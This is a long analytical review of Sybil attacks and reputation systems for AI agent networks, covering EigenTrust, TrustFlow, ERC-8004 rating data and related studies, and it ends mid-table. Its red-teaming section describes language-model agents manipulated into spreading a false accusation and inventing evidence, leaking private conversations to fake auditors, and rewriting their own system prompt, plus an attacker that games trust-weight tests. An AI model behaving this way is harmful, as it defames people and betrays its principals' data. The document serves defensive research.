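EigenTrust depends on treating some agents differently from the rest, so the theorem in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) does not apply to it. That theorem covers only scores that treat all agents alike.

They call a reputation function symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that renaming the agents changes nothing except which name goes with which score. A Sybilproof function is one under which no agent can do better by adding fake accounts. "Better" has two meanings here, as Loiseau (2016), in *Incentives in online systems II*, a set of lecture slides, sets out. A function is value-Sybilproof if fake accounts can't raise the attacker's score, and rank-Sybilproof if they can't improve its position relative to others. The theorem in Loiseau's version is that no symmetric function is rank-Sybilproof. (The trivial exception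 is a function that ranks everyone equally.)

In the proof, the attacker copies the whole network. Suppose agent B ranks below agent A. B's owner registers one fake account for every agent in the market, including B, and has the fakes rate one another as the real agents do. The market now has two identical halves with no ratings between them. If every agent swapped names with its double, the pattern of ratings would stay the same, so a symmetric function must give A and its double the same score. B's owner now controls an account with the same score as A, although no honest agent has rated that account.

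If A was the best provider in the market, nine such copies would give the attacker nine of the ten accounts tied for first place. This attack resembles Kerr and Cohen's proliferation attack, except that the copies also have invented customers. Copying a large market takes many accounts, but the attacker doesn't always need so many. Loiseau gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function is rank-Sybilproof even against attackers who can add only one account.

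Standard PageRank is symmetric because the walker can jump to any page with equal probability. EigenTrust would also be symmetric if every agent were pre-trusted. When p includes only a few chosen agents, the copying attack fails. Trust enters the network at the real pre-trusted agents, and no ratings lead from the real half to the fake one, so every copy scores zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this version of EigenTrust, but it still isn't Sybilproof. In the earlier example, the attacker raised the first account's score from 0.018 to 0.095 by opening a second, even with pre-trusted agents in place.

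The calculation can also start from the buyer, which follows its own ratings, then the ratings given by agents it trusts, and so on. Each buyer therefore gets its own set of scores. *MeritRank* (2022) describes such a system as one where an agent has a positive score only if a path of ratings leads to it from the starting agent. An attacker can copy every account in the market, including the buyer's, but the real buyer still starts from its real account and never reaches the copies.

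The protection this gives depends on how the system uses the paths. If it uses a random walk that restarts at the buyer, a ring can still trap the walker, and the formula for m still applies. A maximum-flow score treats ratings as pipes of limited capacity and measures how much trust can flow from the buyer to a provider. *Anduin* (2026), a reputation system for agent marketplaces, uses this kind of score. Extra accounts behind a narrow pipe don't increase the flow, so the score is value-Sybilproof. According to Loiseau, however, it isn't rank-Sybilproof. An attacker can sometimes overtake a rival by cutting off trust that previously reached the rival through the attacker's account.

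Loiseau lists PathRank as preventing both kinds of gain. It ranks agents by the shortest path of trust from the buyer, where stronger trust makes a link shorter. Any agent ranked ahead of the attacker has a shorter path, which can't pass through the attacker, so the attacker can't lengthen it. But PathRank ignores how many agents vouch for a provider, so one strong recommendation from a trusted agent who is mistaken can outweigh fifty slightly weaker ones.

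Starting from the buyer also brings back the cold-start problem. A buyer with no past dealings has no ratings of its own to follow, so it has to use someone else's starting point. EigenTrust's pre-trusted agents are a shared starting point, which works for newcomers as long as they accept the choice of agents.

All of these defences can fail if an attacker persuades honest agents to trust it. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* describes two systems, SybilGuard and SybilRank, that spread trust from honest accounts by short random walks. Both assume that honest accounts are well connected to one another and that only a few links lead from them to the fake ones, which amounts to assuming q is small. Short walks limit how long a walker can stay in a ring, much as a large value of a does. But Schoenebeck and colleagues showed that attacks at the edge of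 the network, where honest accounts have few connections, defeat such methods.

### TrustFlow: passing trust by topic

A single score also doesn't show what an agent is good at. Under EigenTrust, a respected medical agent that hired a programming agent to write code would make it look trustworthy in medicine. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) instead gives each agent a vector of 384 numbers. The vector's direction represents the agent's fields of expertise, and its length represents how much trust the agent has built up. A language model converts the text of each request into a vector in the same space, where texts about similar subjects have vectors that point in similar directions.

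Trust passes from the agent that makes a request to the agent that receives it. The update rule has the same form as EigenTrust's:

R_j = 0.85 Σ_i w_ij f(R_i, e_ij) + 0.15 T_j + X_j.

Here R_j is agent j's reputation, e_ij is the direction of i's requests to j, and w_ij is the share of i's dealings that go to j. T_j is a starting reputation that the system derives from j's own public content and adjusts for quality and engagement. X_j is outside evidence, such as reputation on other platforms. The function f lets i pass on only reputation relevant to the topic of the request. One version, called projection, passes on only the part of i's reputation that points in the direction of the request.

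The separation between topics is incomplete. In Seliuchenko's data, the similarity between different fields was 0.25 to 0.60 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Under projection, a medical agent that hires a finance agent would therefore still pass on roughly a quarter to three fifths of what it would pass on for a medical request, though the recipient's gain would be in finance. (Scoring agents by skill can create openings of its own, as Xia and Wang found when they let evidence about one skill count towards another.)

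Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on 50 agents in eight fields. Only 70 links between them had readable text. The system inferred the topics of another 612 links from the two agents' profiles and gave those links less weight. Ten search queries each returned five agents. Precision, the share of returned agents that worked in the right field, was 78% without an attack.

| Attack | What the attackers did | Precision |
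|---|---|---|
| Cross-field Sybils | Two finance agents boosted each other through 30 links and sent requests to five well-connected agents through 82 more. | 78% |
| Same-field Sybils | Two medical agents boosted each other through 40 links and sent requests to four others in medicine. | 74% |
| Reputation laundering | An attacker sent requests to a clean agent, which sent requests to a well-connected one. | 78% |
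| Vote ring | Five finance agents formed a closed loop with 75 heavily weighted links. | 80% |

Seliuchenko concludes from these results that TrustFlow resists all four attacks, with a loss of at most 4 percentage points. The test used ten queries with five results each, so a 4-point loss means two fewer correct agents among 50 results. Seliuchenko acknowledges that the test was small.

The choice of measure is a more serious problem. Precision measures whether an agent works in the right field, not whether it is honest, so a dishonest finance agent that came first in a search for finance agents would count as a correct result. The vote ring raised precision, possibly because its members took places from agents in other fields. Precision would improve even if a ring captured every finance query.

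Seliuchenko also reports that the malicious agents ranked in the bottom 30%. Two of them sent 148 requests and still finished 39th and 42nd out of 50. This is better evidence because it concerns the attackers' own ranks. But under the update rule, sending a request gives trust to the agent that receives it. The two Sybil attacks and the laundering attack consisted largely of attackers sending requests to honest agents, which could only help the recipients. In none of the four attacks did the attackers do good work to get honest agents to hire them, which is how the spies and the part-time cheats gained trust in EigenTrust. The results are closest to Kamvar and colleagues' test of a ring that never sent a good file.

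Seliuchenko also gives a theoretical reason for confidence, a ceiling on the total reputation of a group of fake agents. The ceiling depends on the group's starting reputation and outside evidence, but it leaves out trust coming from honest agents. Adding that inflow, as in the derivation of m, raises the ceiling by up to 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 times the inflow. Seliuchenko also notes that each circuit of the five-member ring leaves 44% of the trust that began it. This guarantees a limit, but the trust from successive circuits still adds up. Fake agents also have a source of trust that they would not have under EigenTrust, since T_j gives every agent with convincing public content some trust to start from.

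A better test would let attackers win business from honest buyers first, then measure how many tasks went to the attackers and how much worse the buyers' results became. It would also need more agents and queries.

TrustFlow has an optional defence against attackers that get through. Other agents can flag them, and each flag subtracts reputation. Flags from reputable agents carry more weight, and flags backed by a signed response carry six times as much. This lets complaints lower an agent's reputation, which EigenTrust prevented by counting negative results as zero. In the tests, flagging two malicious agents cut their reputations by 60% to 66%, and flagging the same-field Sybils reversed their gains. All of those flags were correct, and Seliuchenko did not test what happens when reputable agents flag an honest one.

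## A false accusation on Microsoft's network of 100 agents

Researchers at Microsoft got one agent on a working network to publicly accuse another of something it had not done, and watched how the other agents reacted. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes this attack and several others.

The network was an internal platform with more than 100 language-model agents, each acting for a person. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. A timer woke each agent every few minutes so it could post, reply and trade without waiting for instructions. The agents shared a public forum, private messages, a currency and a marketplace. They voted for and against one another's contributions, and these votes determined their reputation scores. An agent whose score fell too low lost access to some tools. The agents had been interacting for weeks when the tests began.

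The earlier trust models reduce reports to numbers, but the agents on this platform also read the accusation in ordinary language, and each decided how to interpret it.

### The smear

The attacker wanted to turn the network against one agent, which Microsoft Research calls Charlie, without leaving a trace. It manipulated a second agent, Bob, into posting a false claim on the forum that Charlie was behaving suspiciously. It then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and add supporting comments. As the thread became more visible, other agents treated the claim as credible and spread it.

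The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and Bob wrote 108 of them. Some agents invented evidence, such as a claim that Charlie had been probing for access permissions. One agent objected that the thread was "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. Agents with low scores lose some of their tools, so objecting was riskier than joining in.

Bob's principal had neither written nor approved the post, and nothing in the thread identified the attacker. A signature on the post would not have helped, because Bob did write it. Any penalty for false reports would also have gone to Bob. A buyer using TRAVOS, for instance, would eventually have learned to discount Bob's reports, but the attacker could have switched to another agent.

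*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a cruder version of this attack in an earlier live test. A researcher impersonated an agent's owner, told the agent about an invented emergency that included defamatory claims about a person, and asked it to spread the news. The agent emailed its whole mailing list and tried to post on Moltbook, a social network for agents. That attack depended on a direct order from someone the agent took to be its owner, whereas on Microsoft's platform the attacker contacted only a few agents and the others joined in on their own.

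### Three accounts that vouched for one another

Another attack exploited agents' attempts to verify claims. The attacker registered three Sybil identities with official-sounding names, using only the ordinary sign-up. Each sent the same agent a differently worded private message about a nonexistent audit and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. An agent that checked with these colleagues was therefore still communicating with the attacker.

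Many agents complied, although Microsoft Research doesn't say how many. One received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had been writing to privately, a summary of each conversation, and the times and numbers of messages. Another worked through a checklist and disclosed its past interactions. A third ran a function that added the attacker's text to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model reads before anything else. This went beyond trust poisoning because it changed the agent's own instructions.

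The three accounts had no record of good work. EigenTrust would have given them a score of zero, since no honest agent had trusted them. They succeeded because their victims treated agreement among three strangers as confirmation. A dishonest seller could presumably use the same trick by having accomplices confirm its references.

Some agents refused. One answered that "a chorus is not a credential", and another called the approach "social engineering by consensus".

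A few agents also became more cautious over time and influenced others. One began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and newcomers adopted the norm before anyone attacked them.

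The manifesto spread much as the smear did, through a popular post that other agents read and repeated, and a post can become popular whether or not it is true. Its advice was also about privacy, which helps against a fake audit but may not help against a false accusation. Agents that see many warnings might be quicker to believe the next one, though Microsoft Research did not test this.

### What the study leaves unmeasured

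Microsoft Research shows that these attacks can work, but reports no success rates, repeated trials or control conditions. Repeating the accusation without the nudging could show whether the early support mattered, and testing a well-founded accusation could show whether the agents can tell it from a false one.

A long thread also isn't proof that the agents believed the claim. The account leaves out how many of the 299 comments supported it and what the agents that didn't comment thought of it.

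For a market, the most important missing number is how much trade Charlie lost. In the earlier example with agents A and B, four false complaints lowered A's score, but A lost no tasks. The accusation against Charlie could have done as little harm to its business, or could have ended it. Comparing Charlie's sales before and after the thread with those of similar agents would have helped to settle this.

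### Why agents believe a trusted accuser

The attack on Charlie used the reputation of a trusted agent. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much that helps in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*. They had language models play 200 seven-player games of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly wolves and the villagers try to identify them. The games produced 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another.

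Yang and colleagues then tested 40 configurations of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model took a villager's position, read the game up to one of these messages, and rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly on the villagers' side) to +3 (strongly on the wolves' side). It then read the message and reported how far its ratings had moved. The table shows the average increase in suspicion of the accused.

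| Model's prior view of the accuser | Accuser was a villager | Accuser was a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Neutral | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Distrusted | 0.33 | 0.14 |

A wolf that had won a model's trust was as persuasive as an honest villager. Larger models were better at resisting accusers they already distrusted, but they believed trusted wolves just as readily. The accusation also made the models trust the accuser more, by about half a point when they already trusted it. A trusted agent could therefore gain from making false accusations, as long as nobody discovers they are false.

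Direct accusations increased suspicion about twice as much as vaguer ones. The effect may be weaker outside the game Werewolf, since its players expect accusations and need them to win. The tests also left out proprietary models, including the GPT models that Microsoft's agents used.

### Many voices and one source

Once other agents repeat an accusation, their agreement looks like further evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a test for whether it is. Let Θ be the fact in question, R the reports already received and Z a new report. The new report adds nothing if

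I(Θ; Z | R) = 0,

where I measures how much Z reveals about Θ to someone who already has R. Bara calls such a report an epistemic Sybil, even if a genuine and honest agent wrote it. An agent that read Bob's post and repeated it in its own words produced one.

Reports can also be partly independent. In a simple statistical model that Bara discusses, the errors of any two reports have the same correlation ρ, and m reports are equivalent to m / (1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, reports from 42 agents are equivalent to slightly less than two independent reports.

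Bara tested the problem by having language-model agents report on invented documents, then combining their reports as if they were independent. With one report, the range of plausible values contained the truth 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, it contained the truth only 26% of the time, because treating the repeated reports as independent made the range far too narrow.

Filtering out similar reports doesn't solve this. Bara proves that no method can always tell repetition from confirmation by reading the reports alone, since two identical reports may come from one source or two. In a test of a filter that grouped similar reports, changing how the reports were written changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the real number of sources changed it by only 0.04. Varying the wording, as the three fake auditors did, would therefore get past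 such a filter.

Letting an agent inspect the original evidence may not be enough either. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents shared a feed containing rumours. They accepted the rumours more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the question. The paper suggests recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent has added itself. Such a record could have shown how many of the comments about Charlie were based only on Bob's post.

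### How one firm voice moves a group

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, explain this kind of spread with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which comes from research on how people in groups change their minds. In every round, each agent mixes the opinion it started with, its current opinion and the opinions of its neighbours, meaning the agents it hears from:

b_i(t + 1) = γ s_i + (1 − γ) α b_i(t) + (1 − γ)(1 − α) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t).

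- b_i(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, and s_i is the opinion it started with.
- γ is the weight it keeps on its starting opinion, which Abedini and colleagues call stubbornness.
- α is its resistance to changing its current opinion.
- w_ij is the share of its attention that goes to neighbour j. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose everyone hears everyone else, and an opinion of 1 means certainty that Charlie is dishonest. The attacker stays at 1 whatever the others think. The honest agents start at 0, keep a weight g on that start (the γ of the formula), and give the attacker a share w of their attention. To keep the algebra short, set α to zero. If the honest agents settle at an opinion b, then

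b = (1 − g)(w + (1 − w)b),

and solving for b gives

b = (1 − g)w / (1 − (1 − g)(1 − w)).

| Weight on own starting opinion, g | w = 0.05 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

When g is zero, the attacker always wins because it is the only agent that never changes its value. Its share of attention, w, affects only how quickly it wins. With w at 0.05, the honest agents reach 0.40 after 10 rounds and 0.90 after 45.

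When g and w are both 0.2, the honest agents move to 0.16 in the first round, 0.26 in the second and 0.33 in the third, and settle at 0.44. The attacker's direct influence accounts for only the first 0.16. The rest comes from honest agents hearing their own changed opinions back from one another, which is another example of the epistemic Sybil problem.

The model also suggests why it mattered that Bob wrote so much. If the 42 agents in the thread had given one another equal attention, Bob's share would have been 1/41, and with g at 0.2 the others would have settled at 0.09. If attention followed the number of comments, Bob's share was 0.36 and they would have settled at 0.59. This value of g is illustrative, as nobody has measured it for these agents. An equal limit on comments per agent would bring Bob's share back down, but an attacker can get around the limit by recruiting more agents.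 Five more that backed the claim as firmly as Bob would raise the result from 0.09 to 0.37.

These figures may be too low, because agents in the model can only average existing opinions. On Microsoft's platform, they also invented new evidence.

### Testing the model on language-model agents

Abedini and colleagues used six language models to test the model in groups of four, six or eight agents, including one attacker. Each group discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. Half the questions tested common sense, and half asked which software tool suited a request. In each round, every agent stated how likely each answer was to be correct. The attacker defended the same randomly chosen wrong answer in every round.

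The formula described the agents' opinions well, although nobody had told them to follow it. When Abedini and colleagues fitted it to all the rounds, it explained between 85% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the type of question. When they fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three.

They measured attack success as the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions that the group answered correctly when there was no attacker. The attacker's position made a large difference to this share. In a star network, one agent at the hub talks to all the others, which talk only to the hub. The table compares the measured success in groups of six with the average honest opinion that the formula gives when g is 0.2, α is zero and every agent divides its attention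 equally.

| Attacker's position | Measured attack success | Average honest opinion in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Fully connected group | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Edge of a star | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The two columns measure different things, so only their rankings can be compared. The hub is the best position for an attacker because the other agents hear only from the hub. Adding honest agents dilutes an attacker's influence elsewhere in the network but does little against an attacker at the hub. A marketplace where every buyer consults the same recommender has this weakness, and a top post on a forum may create nearly the same one.

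Making honest agents more stubborn also reduced attack success in most models. But stubborn agents are slower to accept a correction when they are wrong, and in a market they would be slower to believe a true warning about a cheat.

### Giving each speaker a trust weight

Abedini and colleagues therefore tried to reduce the attacker's share of attention instead. The system's owner asks the agents questions with known answers and gives each agent a trust weight based on its accuracy. The owner then attaches that weight to every message the agent sends and tells the other agents to follow the most trusted speakers rather than the majority.

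In the "warm-up" version, the owner sets the weights from ten questions at the start and never changes them. An agent's weight is its accuracy squared, so 80% correct gives 0.64. In the "sparse" version, every agent's weight starts at 0.5 and the owner updates the weights on a random 20% of the later questions. The combined version starts with a warm-up and then keeps updating the weights.

The defence worked well against an attacker that gave wrong answers from the beginning. Abedini and colleagues also tested an attacker that knew which questions belonged to the warm-up and answered them correctly. The table gives attack success, averaged over the three network positions.

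| Model | No defence | Sparse | Warm-up | Warm-up, attacker games it | Combined, attacker games it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

With GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker converted 9% of honest agents when there was no defence and 95% when it could earn a high trust weight first. The agents had instructions to follow trusted speakers, which now included the attacker. Continuing to update the trust weights repaired much of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence. The sparse version also made MiniMax-M2.5 slightly more vulnerable to the ordinary attacker.

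*MiniRep* addresses the same weakness in debates between agents by rating each agent on its behaviour in the current task as well as on its past record. An agent that starts lying after earning trust can lose influence during that task.

Trust weights would be harder to use against a false accusation. They need an owner who has authority over the whole network and can test agents with questions whose answers the owner already knows, but the owner has no such answer for whether Charlie is honest. Accuracy on test questions also shows only that an agent is competent. Its accusations could still be false, since an agent like Bob might have passed every test before the attacker reached it.

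### What it would cost to stop the gossip

Banning agents from discussing one another would prevent smears but also block true warnings. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents RepuNet, a system in which agents learn whom to trust partly through gossip. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner with a score from −1 to 1. It may pass its opinion on to others and can cut ties to agents it no longer trusts.

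Ren and colleagues ran groups of 20 agents in three situations where agents gain in the short run by cheating: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. The table shows the rate of cooperation over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| System | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
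| Without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip but no reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Cooperation collapsed without RepuNet, but removing only its gossip lowered cooperation by just two to four percentage points, because the agents could still judge each other from their own dealings. With only 20 agents, they had a fair chance of meeting again. Half the agents in the prisoner's dilemma also had instructions to be altruistic, which made cooperation easier to sustain.

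RepuNet did not test false gossip either, since nobody planted any. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving programme was positive. According to the longer 2025 version of the paper, listeners judge gossip partly by the reputation of the agent passing it on, so they would be more inclined to believe an accusation from a well-regarded agent like Bob. They also consider how much of the gossip they heard earlier was unreliable. A run of exposed lies could therefore make them doubt true warnings too.

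Gossip matters more when agents rarely meet the same partner twice. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this with a game in which one agent can give up a payoff c so that another gains a larger payoff b. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour, but it can tell everyone else what the giver did. The giver becomes a recipient in the next round and may then meet a stranger who has heard what it did. If the giver values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now, giving is worthwhile when δb is at least c, provided that others reward generosity and the reports are truthful.

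Without gossip, six of the eight language models never gave anything, and the other two gave 8% and 36% of the time. With gossip, the rates ranged from 60% to 100%. This is much stronger evidence than RepuNet's that closing the gossip channel does harm. The situation resembles a market in which buyers keep meeting strangers.

Zhu and colleagues also added two colluders that gave nothing, praised each other and spread false criticism of honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped giving to the colluders. But that result doesn't show how much the honest agents lost because of the false criticism. The colluders were also easier to expose than Bob, since every agent that dealt with them saw them cheat.

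Zhu and colleagues also tried replacing the gossip with simple good-or-bad ratings, which would be easier to count and filter. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the two ratings. Even when they had one, several models cooperated less than they did with gossip.

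## The ERC-8004 registry: who writes the ratings of blockchain agents

Ratings without an agreed meaning are also a problem in ERC-8004, a proposed standard for publishing agents' identities and ratings on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together and anyone can write to for a small fee. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed ERC-8004 so that agents from different organisations could find and hire one another without already knowing each other. The system went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later.

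The standard has three registries, each a program that runs on the blockchain. The identity registry gives every agent a number and a token that can link to a file describing the agent's services. The reputation registry holds ratings. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as a second party re-running a job. Nobody had put it into service on these three blockchains by mid-May 2026.

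An agent's owner can transfer its token to someone else. The ratings are attached to the agent's number, so a buyer seems to get the seller's reputation too. A dishonest provider could then buy a good record instead of forging one.

### What a rating contains

A feedback record holds the agent's number, the reviewer's wallet address (its account on the blockchain), a value, and up to two tags that name what the value measures, such as "uptime" or "quality". It can also link to a file with comments, task details, and proof of payment. A reviewer can revoke a rating but can't delete it, and anyone can attach a reply.

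Quicknode, which runs a website for browsing the registry, explains that the contract takes the reviewer's address from the transaction itself, so nobody can post under another wallet's address. The ratings can still be uninformative. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows that on 6 February 2026 a reviewer gave agent 9382 on Ethereum a privacy score of 100, with the comment "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments". A different agent, on Base, had received the same score and comment a day earlier.

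In the first draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard, a client needed the provider's permission to leave feedback, which the provider gave when it accepted a task. Another early version required a permission signed by the agent's owner or operator and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The live contract requires neither kind of permission and doesn't limit scores to that range.

Dropping the permission requirement made bad-mouthing easier, because a stranger can now complain about any agent. It made less difference to ballot stuffing, because a dishonest provider could already give permission to its own accounts as easily as to real clients. Under the old rule, the provider could also turn away clients who looked likely to complain.

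The live contract's only rule against false praise bars an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it. The owner can get around this by opening a second wallet, sending it enough money for the fee and posting the rating from there.

### 155,300 ratings

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (June 2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026.

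| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

Most of the 173,473 agents were placeholders. Of these, 49,187 shared one stock description of a trading agent, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain. Reviewers still rated many of the placeholders. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no link to a registration file when the study ended, so a buyer could not learn from the registry what those agents offered.

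*Anduin* cites this study for the claim that agents have received fewer than 4,000 ratings in total, but the true total is 155,300. The figure most likely comes from Ethereum, whose 3,058 ratings are the only count for a single blockchain below 4,000. It could also come from the number of reviewers, who add up to 3,767 across all three blockchains. The passage also quotes the cost of an attack on Base, so it seems to combine the number of ratings on one blockchain with the cost of an attack on another.

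The registry has kept growing. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 386,665 agents and 527,270 ratings on 26 blockchains on 3 August, with 79% of the ratings on Base. Their figures come from a public database and conflict with the earlier ones. They include only 11,705 ratings on BNB Smart Chain, fewer than half as many as Xiong and colleagues found there in May, although nobody can delete a rating.

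### Numbers on different scales

The registry has no official score. A reader chooses which reviewers and tags to include, and the contract returns the plain average of the matching ratings. Xiong and colleagues give four conditions for a buyer to rely on this average. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move the average at will. Each rating must come from a real interaction that others can check. Changing a score must cost an attacker more than they can gain from it. They conclude that the registry met none of these conditions.

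The scales varied even within a single tag. The 19 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers rated out of 5 and others out of 100. All 957 ratings tagged "miner-vouch" on Base had the value 1, meaning yes. An agent with one rating of 100 and one such vouch would average 50.5 across all tags, so the endorsement would cut its score nearly in half.

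Another 764 ratings on Base were above 100, and 730 of those recorded revenue. This is legitimate, because the standard deliberately lets reviewers record response times and dollar amounts as well as opinions. Xiong and colleagues recommend keeping the tags but adding a shared list that defines each tag's unit, its permitted range and whether higher numbers are better, as they are for uptime but not for response time. The list would also include one standard tag for an overall rating. These changes would make honest ratings comparable but would not prevent dishonest ones.

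### Getting over a threshold of 90

Suppose a buyer hires only agents whose average rating is at least 90. One fake rating of 100 raises the average of an agent with a single rating of 82 to 91, enough to qualify. The same fake rating raises the average of an agent with nineteen ratings of 82 only to 82.9.

If an agent has n honest ratings that average m, and nobody can give more than 100, the number of fake 100s it needs is

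n(90 − m) / 10,

rounded up. The table applies this to agents whose honest ratings are all 82. It also shows how many fake ratings an attacker would need if the buyer used the median, the middle rating, instead of the average.

| Honest ratings of 82 | Fake 100s needed with the average | Fake 100s needed with the median | Cost on Base with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $0.003 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | $0.011 |
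| 19 | 16 | 19 | $0.043 |
| 200 | 160 | 200 | $0.43 |

It takes fewer fake ratings to push an agent below the threshold of 90 than to lift one up to it. An agent with nineteen ratings of 85 needs ten fake 100s to raise its average to 90. An agent with nineteen ratings of 95 starts equally far above the threshold, but two fake zeros lower its average to 86.

A long record protects an agent only if ratings are limited to a narrow range. The live contract accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction, so an attacker can shift an agent's average as far as needed with one extreme rating. For the agent with nineteen ratings of 82, a single rating of 20 × 90 − 19 × 82 = 242 would raise the average to 90. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

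Some readers already guard against this. When Quicknode calculates scores, it ignores values outside 0 to 100 and counts only tags that look like ratings. An agent that relied on Quicknode's score would be protected from the −155,000 value, but not from a fake rating of 100.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry limit values to each tag's range and replace the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme ratings. They would also limit how much one reviewer can contribute, since one wallet on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. These changes would stop the attack with one enormous number, but the median would currently add little protection beyond that. Rated agents had an average of only 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain, so an attacker has few honest ratings to outnumber and needs about as many fake ones with a median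 as with an average. Limiting each reviewer's contribution would make the attacker open more wallets, which is also cheap.

### Ratings without a transaction

Almost none of the ratings include evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent. Depending on the blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of them have neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On BNB Smart Chain, none of the 29,444 ratings has either.

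An honest client might not attach proof, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever paid anyone. Many agents pay for services through x402, a payment protocol that usually transfers USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The researchers looked for any USDC transfer of the type x402 uses, to any recipient, and found none from 93.8% of reviewers, who had written 94.9% of the ratings.

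This check is lenient, because a reviewer's payment to one agent counts as support for their rating of any other. It could still miss real customers who paid in another currency or from another wallet, or who used a free service. Such customers would have to be very common to account for most of the ratings.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify. If that is too much to require at first, the registry should at least report ratings with evidence separately from those without it. The current proof-of-payment field isn't enough, because the contract doesn't check what the reviewer writes in it. Even a verified payment may come from a second wallet that the provider controls.

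### The price of one rating

The median cost of posting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The median rated agent needed only one rating of 100 to reach a score of 90, so raising an agent to that score would typically cost the same amounts.

Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of a rating with what agents earn. On Base, agents whose x402 income they could trace had received a median of $0.70, 259 times the cost of a rating. Some agents earned more than the calculation shows, because it leaves out payments to shared wallets and payments through escrow, where a third party holds the money until the job is finished.

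An attacker gains only the extra business that the fake rating brings in, not everything the agent has ever earned. That can't be much for an agent that has earned 70 cents in total, but an attack costs so little that it could still be profitable. The traceable agents' mean income was $16.74, far above the median, so a few of them earn enough to be better targets.

The proposed remedy is to make it more expensive to influence an agent's reputation. A reviewer might have to put up a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes the rating, or ratings might count in proportion to the payments behind them. Deposits require someone who can judge whether a job was done well, which the buyer and provider often disagree about. They would also discourage honest clients, who get nothing for leaving a rating and would have to tie up money to do it.

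### Wallets with the same first funder

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency before it can pay fees, and the ledger shows which account sent it. To look for Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it and grouped wallets that led back to the same source, including across blockchains. They then removed every rating from the flagged reviewers and recalculated the scores.

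| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
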